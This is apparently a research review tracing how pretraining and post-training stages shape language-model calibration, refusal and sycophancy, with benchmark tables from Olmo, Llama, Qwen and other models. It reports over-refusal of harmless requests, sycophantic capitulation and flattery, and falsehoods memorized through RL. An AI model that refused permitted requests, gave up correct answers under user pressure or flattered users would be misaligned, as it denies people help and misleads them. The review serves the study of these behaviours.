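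A model can also be honest about its uncertainty. It is "calibrated" if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when answering directly, including models with 1 billion weights or fewer.

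They argue that pretraining produces calibration as a by-product. If a model is 70 percent confident on questions it gets right only 60 percent of the time, lowering the probability of its most likely answer would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume, plausibly, that pretraining finds these adjustments. The model must also predict which answer it will give before it starts writing, which may be why calibration broke down when models reasoned through math problems step by step. The study compared finished base models, so it doesn't show when during pretraining calibration emerges.

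The argument applies to SFT, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but not to DPO or RL. In one lineage built on Mistral 7B, the SFT version was better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B Instruct with SFT, RL and DPO on identical data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after RL, and the pattern after DPO was similar to RL's. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the Llama 3.1 8B base model was well calibrated on MMLU, but its post-trained versions were significantly overconfident. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4 lost calibration, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes.

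SFT doesn't guarantee reliable confidence, however. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested models after each of ten passes through their SFT data. A score for how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones sometimes fell between consecutive passes, by as much as 0.29. Confidence can still be useful after RL. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that an RL model's confidence was poorly calibrated before the model began reasoning, but afterward was the most useful of the methods compared for picking out reliable answers.

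RL can also teach a model new falsehoods. It usually scores only the final answer, so a correct answer can reinforce false statements made on the way to it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested this by training six Qwen and Olmo models on questions about trivia and stories. They collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, turned each one into a multiple-choice question, and gave these questions to checkpoints saved during RL:

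memorization = (average recall after the false statement was rewarded) − (recall just before)

"Recall" here means choosing the false statement over other wrong options. It rose an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions the models never trained on. For Olmo 3 7B Think, it rose 5.1 points on stories and 4.2 on trivia. On trivia, models memorized a false statement about equally strongly whether or not they had retracted it later in the same reasoning. The models also became less likely to abstain when tested on the rewarded falsehoods.

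The probability that the models would generate the rewarded falsehoods, rather than just choose them from a list, also rose sharply after the relevant updates and stayed higher. The increase in recall is modest and comes from extra training that the researchers designed around knowledge questions, so the effect could be smaller in a developer's usual mix of math, code and conversation.

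## When do models begin to refuse harmful requests?

Models learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones during pretraining, but reliable refusal usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Olmo 3 7B, internal directions for harmfulness become usable about 7 percent of the way through pretraining, while the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer drops most sharply at SFT. However, many base models already refuse some harmful requests, and a few refuse nearly all of them, possibly because their pretraining data includes text from chatbots.

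### Recognizing, refusing and over-refusing

A model *recognizes* a harmful request if the request's content, rather than its wording, makes the model's activations consistently different from those for harmless requests. It *refuses* if it declines the request, and *over-refuses* if it also declines harmless requests, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program.

A model can refuse harmful requests without being able to recognize them. For example, a model that answers "I can't help with that" to every prompt refuses all harmful requests without recognizing any. A base model may recognize a request for malware and still fulfill it, because it predicts how text continues, and in a transcript from a hacking forum the next post would probably provide the malware.

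A refusal rate for harmful requests means little without the rate for harmless ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) reports both rates for five assistants that can write Arabic, using 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts. Before any further training, the assistants refused 70 to 86 percent of the harmful prompts and 8 to 29 percent of the harmless ones.

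### How researchers count refusals

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) counts a response as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appears in its first 300 characters. The main alternative is to use a classifier. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used WildGuard, a model that takes the request and the response and classifies whether the response is a refusal.

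The two methods agree closely in some studies but not in others. They agreed on 97 to 99 percent of the responses that Lu and colleagues checked. But in *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), the refusal rate for one set of answers to unsafe prompts was 53.5 percent when measured by opening phrase and 97.5 percent when measured by WildGuard. Phrase matching misses refusals with unusual wording, which is a particular problem with base models because nobody has trained them to refuse in a standard way.

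Classifiers that detect refusals make mistakes too. Zbib and colleagues had two people judge whether each of 300 responses was a refusal, and the two agreed on 89 percent. Their classifier matched the final human labels 88.7 percent of the time. A difference of a few percentage points in refusal rate between two checkpoints may therefore be labeling error.

A model that doesn't refuse isn't always helping, either. In the same audit, 44 responses to harmful prompts didn't effectively refuse. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed refusal with some compliance, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user somewhere safe. Some studies count unsafe answers instead of refusals, but this creates the opposite problem, because a base model that rambles off topic gives a safe answer without refusing.

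For over-refusal, the usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 prompts that really are unsafe.

### Refusals before assistant training

Language models can refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning, although many researchers used to assume that they learned to refuse only during it. In 2024, a team gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48 percent on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. The team identified refusals by their opening phrases, so the true rate for the base models may be higher.

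Base models may refuse because an assistant in a transcript is quite likely to turn down a harmful request. This is more likely if the training text includes conversations with ChatGPT, which spread across the web after its release in November 2022. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after that date. LLaMA 1 is a useful comparison because its web data predates ChatGPT.

The base version of LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests, so a model doesn't need ChatGPT's text to learn to decline. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were statements that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to fulfill it, while the chat version gave long moral explanations. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma often refused in much the same words as a chat model, and a refusal direction from either the base or the chat version of these models could make the base version refuse more. The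 base and chat versions of LLaMA 1 matched less closely internally.

This suggests that later base models learned the assistant's style of refusal from chatbot text. Comparing three models can't establish this, because they also differ in size and ability, and LLaMA 1's answers were often poor in general. The refusals could also have other causes, since Alibaba added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to Qwen 2's pretraining data, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's.

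The prompt also strongly affects refusal rates. Pythia 12B, whose training text also predates ChatGPT, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming it was unable to comply. The 13 percent is closer to a default rate, because the 100 percent depended on the prompt setting up the assistant's role.

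Newer base models vary just as widely. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates of 48 percent for Llama 3 8B, 35 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16 percent for Mistral 7B. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) used 200 other harmful requests and found refusal rates of 97.5 percent for a Qwen base model, 47.5 percent for a Llama and 29.5 percent for a Ministral.

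Yu and colleagues also searched three base models for the components responsible for refusals. In each model, they found a set containing less than 1 percent of the components that could produce refusals by itself. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse and repeated the search at successive checkpoints. The overlap between the sets from neighboring checkpoints fell from 98 to 78 percent over the first 20 checkpoints, which they interpret as gradual change.

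The search method makes both findings less certain. It selects components for their ability to produce refusals, so it may partly create the behavior it finds. Each search also started from the previous checkpoint's result, which favors selecting similar components from one checkpoint to the next. Independent searches on a single checkpoint produced sets of components that overlapped by only 26 percent.

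### Putting refusals into pretraining

Developers can also teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce such safety data by pretraining models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Three models began training on the safety data, which also included harmful text rewritten to explain its dangers, after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens. A fourth trained only on text that had passed a safety filter.

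Before any SFT, the models that started on the safety data at 20 or 60 percent were the least likely to continue a harmful text under ordinary sampling, and the model trained only on filtered text was the most likely. Starting early let a linear probe separate harmful from harmless text more cleanly, so the best schedule for recognition was not the best for behavior. Models that started later also saw less safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of timing and amount, although more safety data didn't consistently make a model safer.

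*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar effect from adding reflections on safety to pretraining text. The share of attacks that succeeded against the base model fell from 9.9 percent to 2.9 percent, and to 1.0 percent with a variant of the method. The paper also found that SafeLM, an earlier model with refusals in its pretraining data, tended to refuse harmless requests. For example, SafeLM declined a request about a trip to Japan on the grounds that a Shakespearean style would be inappropriate.

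These experiments show that pretraining can teach a model to avoid harmful answers. They don't show how much refusal an ordinary pretraining run teaches.

### When Olmo 3 begins to recognize harm

The most detailed record of recognition comes from an exploratory 2026 study that followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints. Twenty-eight were from the main part of pretraining, starting with the untrained model. The rest covered mid-training, long-context extension, the base model, and the versions after SFT, DPO and RL.

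At each checkpoint, the researchers computed a direction for each of seven kinds of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violations and violence. They used 1,000 harmful prompts of each kind and the same number of harmless ones. They took all the directions from the same layer, chosen because it worked best in the finished model.

They first used the directions as probes on new prompts. A probe's score is the probability that a random harmful prompt lies further along the direction than a random harmless one. The untrained model should score 0.5, the same as guessing. Its actual score was closer to 0.5 on some sets of test prompts than on others.

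| Test prompts | Score of the untrained model |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same datasets | About 0.9 or higher |
| The same prompts, rewritten in different words | About 0.6 to 0.8 for some kinds of harm, near 1 for violence and privacy |
| Harmful prompts and harmless copies with the same sentence structure | Near chance |
| Harmful prompts and harmless copies with a different sentence structure | Well above chance again |

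The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so they differed in vocabulary and sentence form as well as in content. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, which is enough for a probe to tell the datasets apart. Only the matched prompts in the third row removed most of these differences in wording. On the matched prompts, the score started near chance and rose more or less steadily during training, which is consistent with the model learning something about harm.

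Without the matched test, a researcher would have concluded that recognition began at step 0. The artifact also casts doubt on other early probe results. For example, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that a probe for moral content in Olmo 3 scored 100 percent at all 25 checkpoints it tested. Because the score never changed, it can't show when the model began to recognize moral content.

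Comparing the directions gives a second way to estimate when recognition emerged. The similarity between the direction for each kind of harm and a general harmfulness direction changed sharply within the first few thousand steps, then stayed broadly stable. The similarities among the directions for the seven kinds of harm took longer to settle, but mostly had by step 100,000, after about 420 billion tokens or 7 percent of pretraining. Violence, drugs and crime stayed close together, with privacy further away. Some of this arrangement already existed in the untrained model, so wording must account for part of it.

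The directions kept rotating long after that. They formed three groups, with high similarity between checkpoints in each: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training. The largest shift came between the base model and the SFT version, and it persisted through DPO and RL. The study had no checkpoints from within SFT, so it doesn't show whether that shift was sudden. The directions for all seven kinds of harm rotated together, and the average activations for harmless prompts moved at the same times, so much of the change probably reflects a general reorganization of the model rather than new knowledge about harm.

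The researchers also used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished Instruct model, which without steering refused 31 percent of an evenly mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly produced incoherent text. Adding the harmfulness direction from checkpoints at about step 100,000 onward produced a modest but predictable increase in refusals. Directions from post-training had a large effect even at low strength.

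The steering result matters more than the probe scores because it connects recognizing harmful requests to refusing them. A direction that Olmo 3 formed in the first tenth of pretraining, long before its training as an assistant, could still trigger refusals in the finished model. The timing is approximate because the directions came from only six checkpoints.

Olmo 3's representation of moral content forms on a similar schedule. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared the model's moral directions at each checkpoint with those at the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was already 0.869 at step 1,000 and later reached 0.999. SFT then rotated the directions by about 40 degrees, and DPO and RL left them there.

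### What changes at supervised fine-tuning

The refusal direction developed differently. The same study computed one for Olmo 3's base model and one for the finished Instruct model. Their similarity was only 0.155, about twice what chance would produce, so the base model had at most a weak precursor. Across 13 checkpoints near the end of base training, the precursor settled into its final form but got no closer to the Instruct model's refusal direction. Du, Li and colleagues similarly found that a refusal direction from Llama's base model has little effect on its Instruct version.

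*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) narrows the timing further by comparing the released stages of the smaller OLMo 2 1B. The base model refused hardly any of 60 harmful prompts, and every later version refused nearly all of them. A direction that governs refusal had an effect by the SFT stage and a larger one after DPO. Since the stages differ in data, objective and length of training, the comparison doesn't show that DPO itself caused the increase.

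*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each released version of Olmo 3 7B gave an unsafe answer to two sets of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench (440 prompts) and AILuminate (1,200 prompts). "Think" is the version that reasons before answering.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
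|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Instruct went through two rounds of SFT. The first, shared with Think, lowered the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from 39.0 to 8.9 percent, and the second lowered it to 3.0 percent. DPO then raised the rate in both branches. For Instruct, the change on SORRY-Bench from SFT to RL was only about four answers, which could easily be chance. Over the same stages, its number of unsafe answers on AILuminate doubled, from about 58 to 118.

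The increase in unsafe answers after SFT fits Goodfire's finding that some of Olmo's preference pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The finished Olmo 3 assistant is therefore more likely to give an unsafe answer than an earlier version of the model.

A branching experiment supports the view that most refusals come from SFT. Lu and colleagues made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B, trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, and then gave them all the same SFT. Afterward, the copies' refusal rates were within about one percentage point of each other, even though one copy had trained on safety text just before SFT. The safety text affected only how much of the refusal behavior survived later training.

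Models may also be able to learn to refuse harmful requests without SFT. Ai2 also released versions of Olmo 3 trained with RL directly from the base model. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues found that RL on instruction following cut unsafe answers to 10.3 percent, RL on math left them at 35.1 percent, and RL on general tasks raised them to 55.7 percent. Safety therefore changed a lot without SFT, but these rates measure unsafe answers rather than refusals, so the first result may partly reflect useless answers.

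### How quickly fine-tuning produces refusal

Very few examples are enough to change how often a model refuses. Zbib and colleagues trained their five assistants only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, in batches of 32, and tested them every few steps. The table shows the percentage of prompts that two of the models refused.

| Training steps | Llama 3 8B, harmful | Llama 3 8B, harmless | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmless |
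|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9 | 10.4 | 70.0 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 92.7 | 26.5 | 74.2 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 18.4 |
| 15 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 38.6 |
| 30 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 85.4 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.9 |

After 10 training steps, or 320 examples, Llama refused every prompt. ALLaM and Fanar also refused at least 96 percent of harmless prompts by then. The two Qwen models took about 30 steps to pass 80 percent. Part of the jump between steps 5 and 10 may come from the training schedule, which used smaller updates for the first five steps.

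Qwen's slower change is more informative. None of its training examples included an answer to a harmless request, so it wasn't trained to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. Yet by step 10 its refusal rate had risen 22 points on harmful prompts and only 10 on harmless ones. Refusals seem to have increased first on requests that the model already distinguished as harmful. But all five models had been through assistant training before the experiment, so the result can't show how fast refusal forms in a base model.

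Adding helpful answers to the training data prevented the collapse. With only 5 percent refusals in the mix, four of the five models refused more than 92 percent of harmful prompts and 17 to 23 percent of harmless ones. Safety prompts also make up about 5 percent of Olmo 3's second SFT round.

Over-refusal can also peak early in training and then fall. With a training mix of 30 percent refusals, ALLaM refused 40 percent of harmless prompts at step 50 but only 19 percent at step 200, while its refusal of harmful prompts stayed above 92 percent. Llama's over-refusal did not fall in this way. Applying DPO afterward made most of the models it was directly tested on refuse less, but it made Llama refuse more of both harmful and harmless prompts.

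### Does fine-tuning connect recognition to refusal?

Most of these results are consistent with a model learning to distinguish harmful requests during pretraining, because the distinction helps it predict text, and then learning to refuse them during SFT. This would explain why a harmfulness direction from early pretraining can trigger refusals in the finished Olmo 3, why the refusal direction itself is mostly new, and why SFT needs so few examples to teach refusal.

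Base models' refusals are evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which the connection doesn't exist before SFT. A Qwen base model that refuses 97.5 percent of harmful requests already has that connection. Defenders can plausibly reply that such a model has probably trained on assistant text during pretraining, and so has in effect received some of its fine-tuning early, as Olmo 3 did in mid-training. But their claim would then be about the kind of text a model trains on rather than the stage of training. LLaMA 1 and Pythia are harder to explain this way, although their refusals were often claims of inability, and Pythia rarely refused without a special prompt.

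SFT may also do more than connect recognition of harm to refusal. The harmfulness directions shift more at SFT than at any other point, and directions from after SFT steer the model far better than earlier ones. Either SFT improves the model's recognition of harm, or it rotates the model's representations so that older directions no longer fit as well. Testing the SFT version and the base model on matched prompts in the same format would help distinguish these possibilities.

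A more direct test would be to fine-tune Olmo 3 checkpoints from different points in pretraining, such as step 1,000, step 100,000 and the end, on the same small refusal dataset. If models must be able to recognize harmful requests before they can learn to refuse them selectively, the earliest checkpoint should learn to refuse everything or nothing, while the later ones should learn to refuse mainly harmful requests. If all three became equally selective after equally few examples, the models would be learning to recognize harmful requests during SFT, as well as to refuse them. The earliest checkpoint can barely follow a question, so the comparison would also need a harmless control task, such as answering questions about animals in one style and questions about food in another.

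## Which stage of training makes models sycophantic?

Different kinds of sycophancy begin at different stages. Base models already shift their answers toward a view stated in the prompt. The tendency to drop an answer just because the user objects mostly begins in post-training, usually at supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training then makes some models more sycophantic and others slightly less so. In Olmo 3, preference training made the model much more sycophantic on one test, mainly because of which models wrote the answer pairs.

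### The case against preference training

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences. When people compare two answers, they may favor the one that agrees with them, and a model trained on their choices would learn to agree. Mrinank Sharma and others made this case in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of open-ended task. In Anthropic's data on human preferences, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a person chose. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and the models that developers train to predict human preferences sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher too.

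This evidence shows that preference training can reward sycophancy, but not that models lacked it beforehand. In 2022, Ethan Perez and others reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Jerry Wei and others found similar behavior in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning increased it. But that same year, nostalgebraist reported on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy on one of Perez's tests. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review this dispute and argue that each side is right about the behavior it measured.

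The answer affects what developers should fix. Some proposed remedies subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward a model earns in training. If the model had learned sycophancy from its SFT data, these remedies would leave the cause in place. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) add in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that the usual explanation attributes sycophancy to users' tastes rather than to developers' decisions about data.

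### Three tests of three open models

Yang and colleagues tested the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, from base model to finished assistant. Tülu 3's base model is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used three existing benchmarks:

- *SycEval* covers facts. The model answers a math or medical question and faces rebuttals that argue for another answer, some of them with an invented citation. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
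- The *Perez* test covers opinions. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of clear answers that match the user's view, so 50 is neutral.
- *ELEPHANT* covers personal advice. A judge model checks whether an answer comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should have questioned. The score averages four such measures.

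| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
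| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The final versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 have also been through reinforcement learning (RL), and SmolLM3's is a merge of two models.

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92 percent as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary and inconsistent role.

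The 92 percent figure shows that sycophancy was high by the end of SFT, but not that SFT produced it. On SycEval, the SFT checkpoints scored lower than the base models. The percentage is also calculated from zero, although a neutral score on the Perez test is 50. After SFT, Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral, which is 83 percent of the 42.0 points above neutral it reached after preference training.

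The comparison also stops before RL, which raised Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, more than SFT and preference training combined. Yang and colleagues don't count RL as preference training because the method's name, "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards", suggests that a program checks the answers. But Olmo 3's RL also included general conversations graded by a judge model. If the judge gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user, it could have had the same effect as a human rater who preferred them, though the study doesn't test this.

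The clearest effect of SFT is on advice. Olmo 3's base model comforted the user in 47 percent of its coherent replies to open-ended questions. After SFT, the share rose to 84 percent, compared with 19 percent for people answering the same questions. The model already accepted the user's premise before SFT, doing so in 94 percent of its coherent replies, compared with 63 percent for people.

Preference training then changed the form of Olmo 3's sycophancy more than the average suggests. Some ELEPHANT questions are posts by people whom online forum readers judged to be in the wrong. On these posts, preference training increased comforting replies from 74 to 88 percent and replies that avoided direct guidance from 66 to 84 percent, but reduced replies that accepted the poster's premise from 88 to 70 percent. The last two measures are not among the four in the combined score, which rose by only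 4 points.

### Why the base models scored highest on SycEval

In all three lineages, the base model was the most likely to abandon a correct answer on SycEval when the two subjects were combined. This suggests that pretraining produces factual sycophancy and SFT reduces it, but the pattern is different when the subjects are separated.

| Model | Math, base | Math, after SFT | Medicine, base | Medicine, after SFT |
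|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6 | 37.0 | 66.1 | 86.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 76.8 | 46.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 61.2 | 79.6 |

The rate fell by 27 to 30 points on math questions but rose on medical ones, although Olmo 3's small rise could be chance. This may be because post-training teaches models to work through math problems, which lets them check a rebuttal, while they have no comparable way to check an invented medical citation. SmolLM3's mid-training checkpoint, which writes out its reasoning, fits this explanation. It abandoned correct answers after 8 percent of math rebuttals and 70 percent of medical ones. This checkpoint was the least sycophantic version of SmolLM3 on SycEval but the most sycophantic on the Perez test, where it agreed with users' opinions 96 percent of the time.

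The prompts may also have inflated the base models' scores. Base models have no chat template, so Yang and colleagues gave them a plain transcript that ended with the words "Revised Answer:". This label probably makes a text-predicting model more likely to produce a different answer. The assistants received the rebuttal as an ordinary message without the label. SycEval also lacks a neutral follow-up to measure how often a model changes its answer when the user hasn't disagreed.

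Finally, half of the rebuttals come before the question, in a new conversation, and half come after the model has answered. The score therefore combines capitulation with deference, which means moving toward a view stated by the user or another source.

### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues measured deference and capitulation separately, and also separated a suggestion's influence from the model's initial confidence. An answer changes only if the suggestion's influence outweighs the model's preference for its original answer, so a low rate of changed answers can mean either that the suggestion had little influence or that the model's initial confidence was high.

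They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Each multiple-choice question appeared once by itself and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." The researchers read the probability that the model gave to each letter and computed two quantities:

gap = ln P(model's original answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

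The gap is how much more probable the model's own answer is than the suggested one. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. A *flip* occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose the correct answer is C and the user suggests B. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
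| Probability of C and B without the suggestion | 60% and 20% | 97% and 1% |
| Gap without the suggestion | 1.10 | 4.57 |
| Probability of C and B with the suggestion | 25% and 62% | 91% and 7% |
| Gap with the suggestion | −0.91 | 2.56 |
| Push | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Flip? | Yes | No |

The suggestion has the same influence on both models, multiplying the odds of B over C by about 7.5. But only the base model changes its answer, so a researcher who counted changed answers would call the assistant more resistant.

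In real models, post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up by 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. Larger base models did not have much larger leads, and the 70B Llama base model had a smaller lead than the 8B post-trained model. Because their leads were larger, post-trained models switched answers less often than their base models when the user's suggestion came with the question, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard.

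A 2026 study by Victor De Marez and others, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, similarly found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer rather than harder to move. Firmness protects right answers from bad suggestions, but it also protects wrong answers from correction.

### Deference is present in base models

In every base model Yao and colleagues tested, naming an option made that option more likely, and the size of the increase depended on who named it. A professor's statement had more influence than the same claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insisted on an answer had more influence than the professor.

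To see whether post-training preserved these rankings, Yao and colleagues picked ten pairs of sentences and checked which sentence in each pair influenced the model more. They did this for five base models and their post-trained versions on four datasets. The base and post-trained versions agreed in 196 of the 200 comparisons. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference comes from pretraining.

That is true of the ranking, but less true of its strength. Much of the push comes from merely mentioning a letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about the answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, an opinion from the professor or the user made the suggested answer only about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the original answer, as merely mentioning its letter did. By the end of post-training, this factor was about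 7 to 55 in OLMo 2, Qwen and Mistral, but it had hardly changed in the Llama lineage. In three of the four model families, then, most of the deference to a credible source developed after pretraining.

The exact ranking also depends on the prompt format. OLMo 2's base model gave more weight to the user than to the professor, but labeling the speakers "User" and "Assistant" reversed this order.

### Capitulation mostly begins with SFT

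In a second experiment, each model answered the question. The user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or suggesting another answer.

Yao and colleagues sorted the correct answers into five equal groups by their original gap, to compare models at similar levels of firmness. The base versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral abandoned at most 20 percent of their answers in every group except Qwen's two least firm, and close to none in the firmest group. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest.

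Tülu 3's capitulation rate was highest after SFT and fell after preference training. OLMo 2's rate was lowest after SFT and rose after preference training and again after RL. Both lineages with a released SFT checkpoint therefore already capitulated after the first stage of post-training, but the effect of preference training depended on the recipe.

The evidence that capitulation is largely absent from base models comes from only three models. Yao and colleagues excluded OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. They also prompted each base model using its assistant version's chat template. This template neither created nor removed the effect of suggestions that came with the question, but they tested the second turn only with the template.

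Models gave in to an objection much more often when it named another answer. When "I think the answer is B" came with the original question, post-trained models followed it on 12 to 52 percent of the questions they otherwise got right. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61 to 100 percent. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2 gave up all the answers it was most certain of. Yao and colleagues call this "compliance", because a model that treated the reply as evidence would be harder to persuade when it was more certain.

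Base models can give in to this stronger objection too. Llama's base model gave up about half of its answers, however firm they were, while Mistral's gave up almost none of its firmest. Post-training can also help. Qwen 2.5's assistant gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did.

### The internal direction forms much earlier

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a sycophancy direction within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining, which is compatible with capitulation starting later. They derived the direction from passages the model wrote about a character called Alex, and a model can learn to portray a flatterer long before it has any tendency to flatter the user.

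Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested how post-training affects the directions for all four of their traits, using directions from pretraining checkpoints to steer Olmo 3 after SFT, after preference training and after RL. Only the impoliteness direction became less effective at SFT. The evil and sycophancy directions lost much of their effect at preference training, and RL weakened them only slightly more. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates the trait and post-training "tunes its volume".

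They ran a similar test on Apertus 8B. The directions were already present at its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining, and could still steer the finished assistant. Post-training weakened most of them less than it did in Olmo 3.

A model can become harder to steer toward sycophancy and still become more sycophantic by default, as Olmo 3 did during preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a user objected to a correct answer, Olmo 3 abandoned it 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent of the time after preference training. The rate then stayed about the same through RL.

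The two kinds of measurement agree better about the style of sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that few of the sycophantic passages Olmo 3 wrote during pretraining offered emotional validation. In Yang and colleagues' advice test, such validation increased sharply at SFT in all three lineages. Models therefore seem to learn to comfort users when they are trained as assistants, although the wording of the Alex prompts also influenced what the base model wrote.

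### How neutral answer pairs spread sycophancy

Blank and colleagues also found why preference training made Olmo 3 capitulate more. In nearly half of the answer pairs used in this training, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model is better at most tasks, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

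The researchers repeated Olmo 3's preference training with different pairs of writers. They predicted the trained model's capitulation rate from the rates of the two writers:

predictor = ln(rate of the preferred writer ÷ rate of the rejected writer)

For the two Qwen models, this is about 3.1 (ln 22.5). Swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes it to −3.1. Training on the original pairs raised Olmo 3's capitulation from 12 to 35 percent, and training on the swapped pairs lowered it to 0.6 percent. Across 15 models trained with different writers, the predictor accounted for 76 percent of the variation in capitulation.

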